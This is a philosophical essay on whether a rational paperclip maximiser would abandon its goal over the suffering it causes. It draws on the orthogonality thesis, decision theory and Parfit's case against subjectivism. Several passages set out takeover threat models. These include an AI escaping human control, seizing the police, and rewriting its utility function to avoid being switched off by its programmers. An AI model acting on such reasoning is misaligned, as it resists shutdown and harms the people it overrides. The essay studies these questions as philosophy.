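# Whether a rational agent would give up its goal because of the suffering it causes

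## The question, where it was asked, and the argument in five premises

A paperclip maximiser is an imagined, highly capable agent whose only terminal goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. An agent wants a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. The maximiser would want steel, factories and knowledge of metallurgy only as long as they led to more paperclips. Writers on artificial intelligence like the example because hardly anyone thinks the goal is a good one, so nobody confuses the agent's cleverness with the worth of its aim. They usually add that the agent does a great deal of harm, since human bodies contain atoms it could use. That raises the question of whether such an agent, if it were fully rational, would at some point judge that the suffering it causes outweighs what it gains, and give up its goal. Suffering here means experience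 that feels bad to the one who has it, with severe pain as the standard case.

The question came up in roughly this form in 2013, in the comments on an introduction to the theory of rational choice on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and artificial intelligence. *Decision Theory FAQ*, by the user crazy88 and a co-author, illustrated a rule for choosing under ignorance with a diner, Jane, who does not know whether the chef at a new restaurant can cook monkfish and might order a hamburger to be safe. The philosopher David Pearce objected that Jane is irrational if she picks the burger, because she has discounted the cow's much stronger preference not to come to harm. Someone replied that on LessWrong "rationality" means either getting what you want or believing what is true, and that neither settles what you should want.

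The argument soon moved from Jane to the paperclip maximiser. Pearce held that anyone who fully understood suffering would be moved to prevent it. One participant granted something close to this, at least for understanding that involves feeling the other's pain, but argued that such an agent would prefer not to cause suffering only if all else were equal, which it need not be. People put up with suffering for things they value, and a maximiser might put up with its own suffering to make paperclips.

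The commenter whowhowho answered that it depends on how rational the maximiser is. A rational one might realise that there is a point where the suffering outweighs the pleasure it gets from making paperclips, "objectively speaking". Another participant replied that it "just wouldn't", unless one redefined "rational" as something LessWrong does not care about and "objective" as something closer to what people there would call subjective. whowhowho responded that this use of "rational" is centuries old and that the newer use is the one that needs defending. Much of what followed was abuse, but the original claim deserves a more serious response, because each of the terms "rational", "objectively" and "outweighs" raises a real problem.

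### What the words mean

Decision theorists describe what an agent wants with a utility function, which gives higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. The numbers represent only the agent's preferences. In crazy88's example, a person with no money assigns a utility of 0 to getting nothing, 1,000 to getting $1 million and 1,500 to getting $3 million. Offered a certain $1 million or an even chance of $3 million or nothing, this person takes the certain $1 million because its utility of 1,000 is higher than the gamble's average utility of 750, even though the gamble pays more on average.

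Utility in this sense is also distinct from happiness, which is a problem for the sentence from 2013. There whowhowho weighed suffering against the *pleasure* the maximiser gets, but a paperclip maximiser need not get any. Its utility function only has to assign higher numbers to outcomes with more paperclips. An agent that feels nothing could meet that description and still turn a city into paperclips. There is still something to weigh against the suffering, but "pleasure" may be the wrong word for it, and without pleasure it is much less obvious that it has any weight.

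"Rational" has two senses here. Instrumental rationality is skill at choosing means to whatever ends one has. Substantive rationality is responding correctly to reasons, including reasons to have an end or to drop it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) illustrates the difference with an example from Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures, except those that will occur on a future Tuesday. He would rather face agony next Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day, even though he will mind the agony as much as anyone once Tuesday comes. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side and needs only the weaker claim that the man is not necessarily unintelligent. The man could predict and plan flawlessly and still lack some sensitivity to reasons that full rationality requires.

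Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal ("final" is his word for "terminal"). By intelligence he means something like instrumental rationality, that is, skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. He deliberately avoided the word "rationality" because some philosophers build more into it. Suppose there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully grasped them would have to act on them. Bostrom argues that the thesis could still be true, because an agent might be superb at finding means to its ends but lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral facts fully.

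The definition of rationality in the FAQ under which the 2013 dispute broke out fits both senses. Following a textbook, crazy88 calls a decision rational if the agent does what she has "most reason to do" at the time. This separates rational decisions from lucky ones. In 1700, for example, Carl of Sweden attacked a Russian army about ten times the size of his own and won because a blizzard blinded the Russians. His decision was irrational even though it turned out right. If all reasons come from what the agent prefers, "most reason to do" describes instrumental rationality, which is the sense the rest of the FAQ uses. But a maximiser that plans flawlessly may still constantly fail to do what it has most reason to do, if some reasons hold whatever the agent prefers.

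### The argument for "yes"

Nobody in the thread set the argument out in steps. One participant came closest, putting a footnote on each contested word. This participant conceded that if there is an objective ranking of the maximiser's gain against the suffering, and if being rational includes taking such rankings into account, then a rational maximiser might see that the suffering outweighs the gain, and might even give up paperclips for something more important. A maximiser that did not know of the ranking, or was not rational in this sense, might carry on. The same participant said whowhowho seemed to assume that every agent good enough at reshaping the world is also rational in this fuller sense, and that making paperclips is objectively less valuable than avoiding human suffering.

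Both assumptions are there, and both are bundles. Untied, the argument has five premises.

1. Suffering gives every agent a reason not to cause it, whatever the agent wants.
2. This reason covers the suffering of others, and the agent's own goal does not cancel it.
3. A capable enough agent would come to know what suffering is and that it matters.
4. This knowledge would move the agent strongly enough to override its terminal goal.
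5. Measured on a common scale, the suffering does at some point exceed the value gained.

If all five premises are true, a capable enough paperclip maximiser that causes enough suffering will stop. One can reject any of them while keeping the others.

Premise 1 is false if all reasons come from desires, since the maximiser has no desire that bears on suffering except where suffering affects output. An egoist could accept premise 1 for a person's own pain but reject premise 2, on the grounds that pain gives a reason only to the person who feels it, so a maximiser that feels nothing has no such reason. The clause about cancelling distinguishes a reason that is removed from one that is outweighed. If I have promised to meet you and you release me from the promise, my reason to turn up is gone. If I pass a drowning child on the way, I still have that reason, but the reason to save the child outweighs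 it. The argument for "yes" requires that the goal of making paperclips can at most compete with the reason against causing pain, as saving the child competes with keeping the appointment, and cannot cancel it.

Premise 3 combines a fact about minds with a claim about value, and an agent might learn the fact without ever accepting the claim. In the 2013 thread, the commenter pragmatist argued that if harming cows really is bad, then rationality, in the sense of believing what is true, requires believing that it is bad. Another commenter, Larks, replied that this requires us to believe the moral facts if there are any, but does not establish that there are any. That seems right, so premise 3 depends on something like premise 1, because the agent can come to know that suffering matters only if it does matter.

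The difficulty with premise 4 is how strongly the agent would be moved. It might feel a slight pull from what it knows about pain and still go on making paperclips, just as people can think they ought to give more to charity and not do it. Premise 5 would be easy to defend if paperclips were worth nothing, because any pain would then outweigh them. But if satisfying the maximiser's goal has even a little value, the number of paperclips matters, and the agent aims to make a very large number.

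This argument is also stronger than what whowhowho wrote, which was only that a rational maximiser *might* realise such a thing. That would be true if even one possible maximiser thought the matter over and stopped, and few would deny it. The five premises are about any agent that is capable enough, and they imply that such an agent *would* stop, which is the claim worth arguing over.

### Whether it could exist, what it would do, and what to call it

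People who argue about paperclip maximisers tend to mix up three questions: whether such an agent could exist, what it would do as it learned more, and whether it deserves to be called irrational.

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which agents could exist. As the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky states it in *Orthogonality Thesis*, the space of possible designs contains at least one arbitrarily intelligent agent for any kind of goal that is feasible to pursue. This does not mean that every design could have every goal, or that anyone would want to build such an agent. The thesis is also not a claim about how things ought to be, and Yudkowsky intends it to be compatible with believing that paperclip maximisers are both possible and a moral catastrophe.

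Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, complains that people can defend the thesis in a sense that is true but useless, then apply it in a sense that is useful but implausible, without noticing the switch. He tries the usual arguments on other odd cases: arbitrarily powerful agents with circular preferences, agents that cannot reflect, and agents that want to maximise phlogiston (the fire-substance of early chemistry, which does not exist). He finds that his mind "gets very slippery". His worry is fair, because we can't infer from the possibility of a stable paperclip maximiser how common such agents would be, or whether one built in a particular way would keep its goal through a thousand years of study.

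The bare possibility matters more here than Geraschenko's complaint suggests, because the argument for "yes" is about every agent above some level of capability. One possible agent above that level would refute it if the agent knew all about suffering, caused as much of it as premise 5 requires, and went on making paperclips. So anyone who accepts all five premises has to reject the orthogonality thesis, at least for the most capable agents, rather than dismiss it as a technicality.

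Whether we call such an agent "rational" matters least. An agent that can build Dyson spheres, shells of collectors that capture a star's output, will act the same way whether or not philosophers call its ends reasonable. Yudkowsky makes this point against what he calls thick definitions, which build a judgment of an agent's ends into the word "intelligent" or "rational". Bostrom keeps to the thin sense, which leaves that judgment out, for a similar reason. He says it is the relevant sense for working out what different systems would do.

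### Whether the dispute is only about words

Several people in the thread thought the two sides disagreed only about the meaning of "rational." ArisKatsaris told whowhowho that anyone who wants the word to include being moral disagrees with LessWrong about terminology, not substance. Another participant begged both sides to say which definition they were using each time. In this participant's view, whowhowho meant something broad that includes instrumental rationality, while the opponent meant only instrumental rationality. Replying to a claim about the narrow sense by saying it is untrue of the broad sense does not advance the argument.

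The text they were commenting on, *Decision Theory FAQ*, contains a test for cases like this. It discusses Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor with a perfect record offers you two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to take that box alone, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Causal decision theorists say to take both, because your choice can no longer change what is inside. Evidential decision theorists say to take only the opaque box, because the people who do so get rich. Each camp calls its own choice rational. The FAQ, citing the philosopher David Chalmers, denies that this makes the dispute "merely verbal", since the two procedures lead to different outcomes. If the word "rational" were banned, one agent would still get $1,000 and the other $1 million.

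The same test can be applied to the maximiser. If "rational" means only instrumentally rational, as the LessWrong side wanted, the two sides still disagree about whether a maximiser that keeps learning would go on making paperclips, so their dispute is not just about the word. Accused of quibbling, whowhowho argued that instrumental rationality, pursued far enough, turns into the wider kind. An agent cannot know in advance which knowledge will help it make paperclips, so it has to investigate everything, including conscious experience, and may change its mind about what is worth doing. whowhowho compared it to a person who studies theology in order to write better defences of Christianity and ends up convinced that there are no good arguments for it. Others thought that a maximiser would foresee this danger and guard against it.

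One can also use the test to sort objections to the orthogonality thesis, several of which Yudkowsky lists. Some are only about words, such as refusing to call an agent that builds Dyson spheres intelligent, or insisting that it does not "truly understand" goodness even though it predicts without error everything humans will say and think about goodness. These objections don't change what the agent does. The objection that a paperclip maximiser must have some mental defect that makes it less capable is different, because it is a claim about what such agents can do and could turn out false.

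People who agree that the maximiser will never stop can still disagree about whether it has a reason to. The test does not detect this second disagreement, because no outcome depends on it. Someone who accepts premises 1 and 2 thinks the maximiser does have a reason to stop, and is making a mistake even if nothing could ever bring it to see this. Someone who thinks that all reasons come from desires denies it. The two could agree on what every word means and on every event in the history of the universe and still disagree about this. Watching the maximiser would not settle the matter either. As Yudkowsky observes, it selects its actions, and even its own new code, by the number of paperclips to expect, so its conduct is no evidence about what is justified. A sceptic who calls the disagreement empty because it has no observable consequences is taking a position on whether such reasons exist,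 and that position needs an argument too.

So ArisKatsaris was right about the label but wrong about the rest. That leaves a prediction about behaviour and a claim about reasons, and neither establishes the other. Bostrom leaves open the possibility that the maximiser has overwhelming reason to stop but never acts on it. It could also stop for no good reason, for example because its designers secured the goal poorly and learning corrupted it. Premises 1, 2 and 5 would be enough to show that the maximiser ought to stop, but the argument also needs premises 3 and 4 to show that it will.

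## How the agent's own calculation treats suffering

If "rational" means only instrumentally rational, we can write down the calculation that determines how the maximiser responds to suffering. The idea behind it goes back to the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who wrote in 1739 that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. He thought that reason deals with what is true or false, and that a preference, unlike a belief, is neither. He was not recommending this preference. He also allowed that we can loosely call a preference unreasonable if it rests on a false belief or if the person chooses means that won't work. For example, destroying the world to save one's finger from a scratch is unreasonable in this sense if the explosion will scratch the finger anyway.

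Almost everyone accepts that instrumental rationality is part of acting rationally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) notes that some philosophers have argued that acting rationally involves nothing more. That would threaten the authority of morality, because someone whose ends left no room for morality would make no mistake by ignoring it.

### What the axioms require

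John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made this idea precise in their 1944 book on game theory. They considered an agent that chooses between gambles and set out conditions that its preferences should meet. Textbooks usually give four:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, there is some gamble between X and Z that it finds exactly as good as Y.
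- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z, whatever Z is. The same holds for any other odds.

An agent that meets all four conditions behaves as if it gave each outcome a number and always chose the gamble with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by probability. The agent's preferences determine the numbers except for the zero point and the unit, which are arbitrary, as they are in the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. We therefore cannot use the numbers alone to compare one agent's gain with another's loss.

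The four conditions constrain how an agent's preferences fit together but not what it prefers. If an agent that wants as little pain in the world as possible meets all four, then an agent with exactly the reverse preferences, which wants as much pain as possible, meets them too.

The conditions rule out giving suffering absolute priority. An agent might want paperclips but refuse any risk of pain, however small, to get more of them. This violates continuity, because the agent would always take slightly fewer paperclips over a gamble with any chance of pain. An agent that put paperclips first and used suffering only to break ties would also violate continuity. An agent that meets the conditions and cares about both paperclips and avoiding suffering will accept a small enough risk to one for the sake of the other.

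Having a goal also doesn't automatically create a reason to pursue it. In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz uses the example of a murderer, who can't give himself a reason to poison his victim just by making the killing his goal. Similarly, the maximiser can work out which plan yields more paperclips, but this doesn't show that it has any reason to want them.

### Two plans

Suppose the maximiser has to choose between two plans. Plan A makes 1,000,000 paperclips and causes 1,000 person-days of severe pain, perhaps because the factory poisons the people who live nearby. Plan B makes 990,000 paperclips and causes no pain. Let the agent's utility function be

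U = clips − w × pain-days

where w is the number of paperclips the agent would give up to prevent one person's day of severe pain.

| w | Utility of Plan A | Utility of Plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 990,000 | A |
| 5 | 995,000 | 990,000 | A |
| 10 | 990,000 | 990,000 | indifferent |
| 20 | 980,000 | 990,000 | B |

The agent picks Plan B only if w is greater than 10, because Plan A yields 10 extra paperclips for each day of pain. Doubling the size of both plans would not change this.

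A strict paperclip maximiser has a w of 0. If two plans each made a million paperclips and only one hurt people, it would have no preference between them. One participant in the 2013 thread granted that an agent that really felt others' pain would avoid causing it if all else were equal. Such an agent would need a w above 0, so it would not be a pure paperclip maximiser.

A pure maximiser may still choose Plan B. Suppose the neighbours might find out about the poison and close the factory before it makes any paperclips. If the chance of this is more than 1%, Plan A yields fewer than 990,000 paperclips on average, and the agent chooses Plan B even with w at 0. Suffering matters to the agent here only because it disrupts production, since people in pain complain, resist and call the police.

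Avoiding suffering because it threatens the goal is different from minding it, though both can lead to the same choice. At a 2% risk of closure, an agent with a w of 0 and an agent with a w of 20 both choose Plan B. If the risk falls to 0.1%, perhaps because the agent now controls the police, the agent with a w of 0 expects 999,000 paperclips from Plan A and switches to it, while the agent with a w of 20 still chooses Plan B. Bostrom warns of this kind of change in an agent that wants to calculate as many decimals of pi as possible. It might promote human welfare as long as that helped the calculation, then destroy people as soon as it expected that to produce more decimals.

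### If the agent itself feels pain

Suppose that the maximiser can feel pain too, and that Plan A would put it in severe pain for 1,000 days and harm nobody else. In people, pain usually comes with a desire for it to stop. If that is true of this agent, and it wants the pain to stop as an end in itself, then paperclips are not its only terminal goal. Its utility function needs another term, with a weight v for each day of its own pain, and it will choose Plan B if v is greater than 10. An agent with a v of 50 and a w of 0 would go to great lengths to avoid its own pain but would still give no weight to anyone else's.

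The agent's pain might instead have no influence on what it wants. Then v is 0, and the agent keeps making paperclips even in agony. It would get rid of the pain only if the pain interfered with production, for example by disrupting its planning. One can doubt whether a state that the agent doesn't want to end is really pain, but instrumental rationality doesn't rule out this case, just as it doesn't rule out Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays.

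### Why it would not choose to care more

An agent that can rewrite its own code could set w to any number. Bostrom argues that it would normally have an instrumental reason not to change w, because an agent is more likely to achieve its present terminal goals if it still has them in the future. He calls this goal-content integrity. Suppose the maximiser predicts that it will make 1,000,000 paperclips if it leaves w at 0, but that if it sets w to 20 it will choose Plan B and make 990,000. It compares these futures using its present utility function, which doesn't count pain, so it treats the change only as a loss of 10,000 paperclips. Yudkowsky compares this to offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to murder people. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want people to be murdered and knows that he would murder them if he took the pill.

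The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why such an intelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal by some more fundamental measure, and switch to it. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that an agent that did this never had the goal of maximising paperclips, only of making them until it found something worthier. He later conceded that this reply is somewhat circular. It assumes that a stable goal of maximising paperclips is possible, which is part of what his opponents deny.

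Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent might deliberately change its terminal goals: it wants others to trust it, others have preferences about its goals, it has a terminal goal about its own goals (such as being motivated by compassion), or storing part of its utility function takes more resources than that part is worth. An agent that wanted to become compassionate would raise w, but it would already want something besides paperclips. Saving storage is a reason to delete parts of the utility function, not to add concern for suffering. So a pure maximiser would deliberately raise w only because of other agents.

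*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes how an agent might change its own goal. A paperclip maximiser reaches human-level intelligence and realises that its programmers will probably turn it off. They would not believe a promise to look after them, because it would break the promise once it no longer feared them. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what its programmers want, because it expects this to produce more paperclips than being turned off would. Later it extends its concern to all of humanity and makes its code easier to read so that people can verify the change. It no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips by the time it is strong enough to do so.

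The agent makes the change only if it expects to do better by its old utility function, it cares how others treat it, and others can see at least part of its utility function. In the example of the two plans, suppose inspectors can read w and close any factory whose owner has a w of 10 or less. With w at 0 the agent makes nothing, and with w at 20 it makes 990,000 paperclips. It raises w to make more paperclips, not because suffering is bad. Afterwards it does mind suffering, so it would choose Plan B even if the inspectors left. If the inspectors had been sadists who closed any factory whose owner didn't want people to suffer, the same calculation would have led it to a negative w.

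Häggström gives a cruder example. A more powerful machine threatens to destroy the paperclip maximiser and every paperclip it finds, unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. In return, it offers to maintain a heap of a hundred million billion paperclips. The maximiser agrees because that leaves more paperclips. Häggström notes that this works for causal and evidential decision theorists, but apparently not for an agent that follows functional decision theory, a newer and disputed theory designed partly to make agents immune to this kind of blackmail.

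Neither example has much bearing on an agent that has nobody to fear. Miller and colleagues accept that the orthogonality thesis applies in full to an agent far more powerful than anything around it, but they think fierce competition between equals would force agents to abandon nearly all their original goals for whatever helped them survive. They reject only a strong version of the thesis, that almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. Their examples don't refute a weaker version, that each such combination is possible in some environment.

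In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. An instrumentally rational agent takes the means to the goals it has, and an agent that has dropped a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue any goal of its own. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of their paper responds with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. This will take two days, and she knows she will lose the goal after the first day unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. She doesn't press it. The critic agrees that she does nothing irrational on the second day, when she no longer cares about the wall, but argues that she made a mistake on the first day, when she still wanted it blue and chose something that would prevent it.

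The critic seems right about the maximiser. Its utility function counts all the paperclips there will ever be, whether or not the maximiser still wants them at the time, so giving up the goal scores worse than keeping it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also finds through decision theory that instrumental rationality biases an agent towards preserving its desires, even if they are chosen at random. An agent that cared only about achieving whatever it wanted at each moment would instead want to give itself very easy goals, as another participant in the discussion points out.

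Even if Southan and colleagues are right, the maximiser would be permitted, but not required, to drop its goal. One of them says in the discussion that they do not predict machines will do so. The same author adds that an agent with well-being may have further reasons to keep or abandon a goal, depending on how the goal affects its life. A maximiser whose work kept it in constant pain might be imprudent to go on wanting paperclips. This is a different kind of reason, though, and it concerns only the agent's own pain.

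### Whether anyone could build such an agent

All of this assumes that a highly capable agent can have a w of 0. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which concerns intelligence rather than full rationality, it can. He doesn't want the thesis to depend on Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate action. Even if Hume was wrong and certain beliefs about what is good do motivate whoever holds them, the agent might have a desire strong enough to override them, or become very intelligent without acquiring them. It might even be so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to a belief or a desire.

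In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong argues more directly that such agents can exist. He admits that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be much less intelligent won't stay intelligent for long, and an agent can't function if describing its goal takes five planets' worth of material, but neither problem applies to the goal of making paperclips.

Armstrong begins with AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power that maximises whatever reward signal it is given. Nobody could build AIXI, but we can imagine a being with similar resources that wants paperclips and tries to design a machine that could exist in our world and would make as many as possible. If it would succeed, then such a machine is possible, even though its designer isn't. Anyone who denies that the machine is possible has to say that this designer would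 fail, that a highly motivated human society would fail even with a million years and huge resources, and that no training or evolutionary pressure could produce one. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong.

For machines that people might build, the simplest case is a design with a separate utility function. A programmer could change w from 20 to 0 without changing the agent's ability to plan and predict. But many designs, including neural networks, have no separate utility function. For these, Armstrong relies partly on the range of things people have wanted, from sainthood to serial murder. He thinks we could build an AI with any goal that even one person has had. He claims only to have made the thesis more likely for machines we could build, not to have proved it.

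Yudkowsky's argument is stronger on planning than on motivation. A society might make paperclips for a million years because someone paid it to, but its members would want the money for other things, and might stop if the work caused enough misery. Yudkowsky tries to address this by arguing that an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could solve problems at least as well as people could if aliens paid them for each paperclip. He recognises that this would be false if wanting paperclips for their own sake required a defect that both kept the agent from realising how pointless they were and limited its intelligence. His opponents need to show that there is such a defect.

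### Whether real intelligence examines its own ends

*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) argues that the usual case for fearing AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. Instrumental intelligence finds the means to a given goal. General intelligence is human-like intelligence or a greater degree of it, and includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. For example, an adult playing chess with a young child may decide that winning isn't the point and let the child win. An AI that could escape human control would need general intelligence, since a program that only looks for good chess moves doesn't take into account power stations or people who might switch it off. But if an AI can step back far enough to consider those, it can presumably also examine its goal.

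Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. People who worry about such a system readily suppose it could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. They don't suppose it could realise that stabbing a human hurts them and should therefore be avoided, everything else being equal, or that dominating the world may involve suffering. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose the system could have the first kind of thought but not the second.

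Häggström agrees that a superintelligent agent could reflect on its terminal goal, and thinks it sometimes would. He expects it to change the goal only in special cases such as the ultimatum, because it would judge any new goal by the one it already has. He also doubts that there are two kinds of intelligence, since he can't think of any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal.

Häggström responds to the point about missing thoughts by distinguishing the ability to consider a claim from the ability to conclude that it is true. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. One of the thoughts on Müller and Cannon's list is that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. This is false for an agent that cares only about winning at Go, because the utility of killing them is exactly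 zero, as in the two-plan example when w is 0. If we reword the claim to be about the world's total pleasure minus suffering, the agent can see that it is true. But Häggström says the agent has no reason to care, since it wants only to win at Go.

Müller and Cannon's own examples fit his view quite well. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier who follows orders, and general intelligence to a general who keeps rethinking the problem and may give up a battle to win the war. But the general never stops trying to win the war. The adult who lets the child win at chess has more than one goal, and cares more about the child's enjoyment than about the game. Müller and Cannon say that people often reflect on their goals when those goals conflict. The maximiser has only one terminal goal, so it has no such conflict.

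Häggström's reply has a gap too. He reads "negative utility" and "better" as relative to the agent's own goal, so by definition the agent can't discover that its goal is bad. Müller and Cannon could fairly object that this assumes what he needs to show. He sees the problem, and grants that the answer might be different if there were objective moral truths that the agent could learn and that would move it to act. So reflection can lead the agent to give up its goal only if there is something for it to discover and the discovery affects what it does.

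### Whether a simple goal would survive

Armstrong's thesis is about which agents can exist, and he sets aside the question of how an agent's goals change as it becomes more intelligent. The forum user lumpenspace (2026) focuses on that question in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*. Lumpenspace accepts that a paperclip maximiser is possible, but denies that we should expect an agent that keeps reflecting, improving itself and competing with others to keep such a simple goal.

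According to lumpenspace, keeping the paperclip goal would put the agent at a disadvantage. "Paperclip" is a human-scale idea about bent wire, so the agent would have to keep translating it into whatever physics it came to believe in. It would also have to resist changes that would make it more adaptable, and go on treating the goal as final after learning that training had produced it by accident. Rivals that pursued intelligence and power directly would have no such burden, and lumpenspace expects them to win over time.

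One objection is that a maximiser could do science and gather resources for as long as they were useful, just as its rivals would. lumpenspace accepts this but doubts that the arrangement would survive repeated major changes in how the agent understands the world. A commenter pointed out that ants are very successful without being clever, and that competition might favour huge numbers of simple, fast-changing agents over very intelligent ones. lumpenspace replied that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt.

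Other critics thought the essay failed to counter the orthogonality thesis, because the thesis never implied that every goal does equally well in competition. They are partly right, but people do stretch the thesis, as Geraschenko complained. According to *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, some claim that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation. The essay is a reasonable response to that stronger claim.

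The argument is less convincing if a maximiser gains control early and eliminates its rivals before competition can weaken its goal. lumpenspace calls this the real crux, and replies that keeping control of everything forever would be a very hard intellectual problem. That is probably true, but it only shows that the agent would need to be intelligent, and a maximiser could want intelligence as a means to more paperclips. With no rivals left, there would also be much less of the selection the argument relies on.

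*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the related objection that the paperclip scenario is highly unrealistic because it assumes that intelligence and values are completely separate. The paper argues that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence has values built into it. That may be true of animals, but it doesn't tell us which values a machine would have. A machine that learned whatever it needed to make paperclips would also have values built into its intelligence, but those values would be about paperclips.

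Even if these objections succeed, they don't make the agent care about suffering. lumpenspace expects the winning agents to value intelligence itself, and warns that a real superintelligence might not care at all whether we survive. Such an agent might give up paperclips because wanting them put it at a disadvantage, and then use Plan A's factory to make computer chips. The factory would still cause 1,000 days of pain, and the agent's w would still be 0.

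## Whether suffering gives every agent a reason, whatever it wants

In the example of the two plans, a maximiser with a w of 0 poisons the neighbours and makes no mistake by its own standards. According to premise 1, it still makes a mistake, because suffering gives every agent a reason not to cause it, whatever the agent wants. Most philosophers who reject this premise do so because they accept subjectivism about reasons, the view that all reasons for action come from the agent's own desires.

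In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) starts with the simplest version of subjectivism, on which people have most reason to do whatever would best achieve what they actually want. A more careful version, which he calls the Deliberative Theory, counts only what they would want if they knew the relevant facts, thought clearly and were free from distorting influences. Neither version gives grounds for criticising a desire that meets these conditions. If someone who knew all the facts still preferred the end of the world to a scratched finger, as in Hume's example, and owned a Doomsday Machine, both versions imply that it would be rational for them to use it to avoid the scratch.

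A subjectivist can reply that nobody who knew the facts and thought clearly would want such a thing. whowhowho said something similar about the maximiser in 2013. Parfit answers that if subjectivists refuse to count anyone with the desire as a clear thinker, they have already conceded that some desires are irrational in themselves. If the reply is instead a prediction about clear thinkers, it may be false. Even if it is true, a complete theory of rationality should determine whether the desire is irrational, rather than rely on nobody ever having it. Likewise, if the maximiser learned everything there is to know and still wanted only paperclips, the theory should determine whether it had a reason to spare the neighbours.

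### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

Parfit's best-known example of an irrational desire, which Bostrom borrowed, is a man who is indifferent to pain if it falls on a future Tuesday. Offered a very painful operation on Tuesday or a much milder one on Wednesday, he picks Tuesday. He has no false beliefs that could explain this. He knows that Tuesday's operation will hurt more, that he will be the one in pain, and that Tuesday is just a name on a calendar.

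People can have good reasons to choose the worse of two pains. They might see it as penance, want to toughen themselves up, or think that suffering brings wisdom. But the man with Future Tuesday Indifference prefers the worse pain only because it falls on a Tuesday, and Parfit says that this is no reason to prefer it.

Parfit expected readers to object that the case is too bizarre to judge, so he compared it with a familiar attitude. Many people care more about the near future than about the distant future. A man might instead care equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything after that. He would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now, because the longer pain is more than a year away. His attitude is a cruder form of the common one but much harder to defend, because it is hard to see why one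 extra week should halve a pain's importance.

None of this makes odd desires irrational as such. Parfit borrows Thomas Nagel's example of someone who wants there to be parsley on the moon, and calls this desire "an excellent whim". He thinks a desire is irrational if its object is in no respect worth desiring, or is worth avoiding. Wanting a few paperclips for their own sake might pass as a whim too, so the objection to the maximiser has to be about the pain it causes, not just the silliness of wanting paperclips.

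### The agony argument

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit used a simpler case to argue that subjectivism is false. Imagine someone who knows that a future event will put him in agony. He has thought about it as carefully as anyone could, and he still has no desire to avoid it. The agony won't get in the way of anything else he now wants, either. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If all reasons come from what a person wants now, this man has no reason to avoid his future agony.
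2. Everyone has a reason to avoid future agony, including this man.
3. So not all reasons come from what a person wants now.

Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, explains why the objection about agony is more troubling for subjectivists than the traditional objection that people have reasons to be moral even if they don't care about morality. Many subjectivists are willing to accept that some people have no reason to be moral, but it is much harder to accept that some have no reason to avoid agony.

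Parfit defines agony in terms of dislike, and he doesn't think any sensation is bad in itself. For him, a sensation is painful in the sense that matters only if the person having it dislikes it, and people have no reason to dislike the sensations they do. But once someone intensely dislikes a sensation, they are in a bad state, and Parfit thinks they have a reason to want not to be in it. He also distinguishes disliking a sensation, which people can do only while they have it, from wanting not to be in a state they dislike, which they can do years in advance. The man in the argument will dislike his agony as much as anyone would, but he has no desire now to avoid it.

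Some subjectivists reject step 2. Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, illustrates their position with a young mountaineer who jumps from rock to rock at the edge of a cliff without a rope. If he falls, he may spend the rest of his life disabled and cursing his younger self, but he doesn't care about that now. If only present desires give reasons, he has no reason to be careful. Shemmer himself thinks future pain sometimes gives people a present reason, but not always. He adds that we don't usually call people irrational for differing in how much weight they give it.

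Sobel instead accepts step 2, and with it the conclusion that not all reasons come from what a person wants now. But he thinks a subjectivist can accept this too, by letting future desires also give people reasons now. He argues that disliking a sensation is a kind of desire, or close enough to one for a subjectivist to count it, so the man will have a reason to stop the agony when it comes. To show that this gives the man a reason now, Sobel adds the principle that if someone will later have a reason to get something, they now have a reason to help bring it about. He compares this with the principle that anyone with a reason to pursue an end also has a reason to take the necessary means. Both principles extend people's reasons to actions they can take, without adding new things for them to care about.

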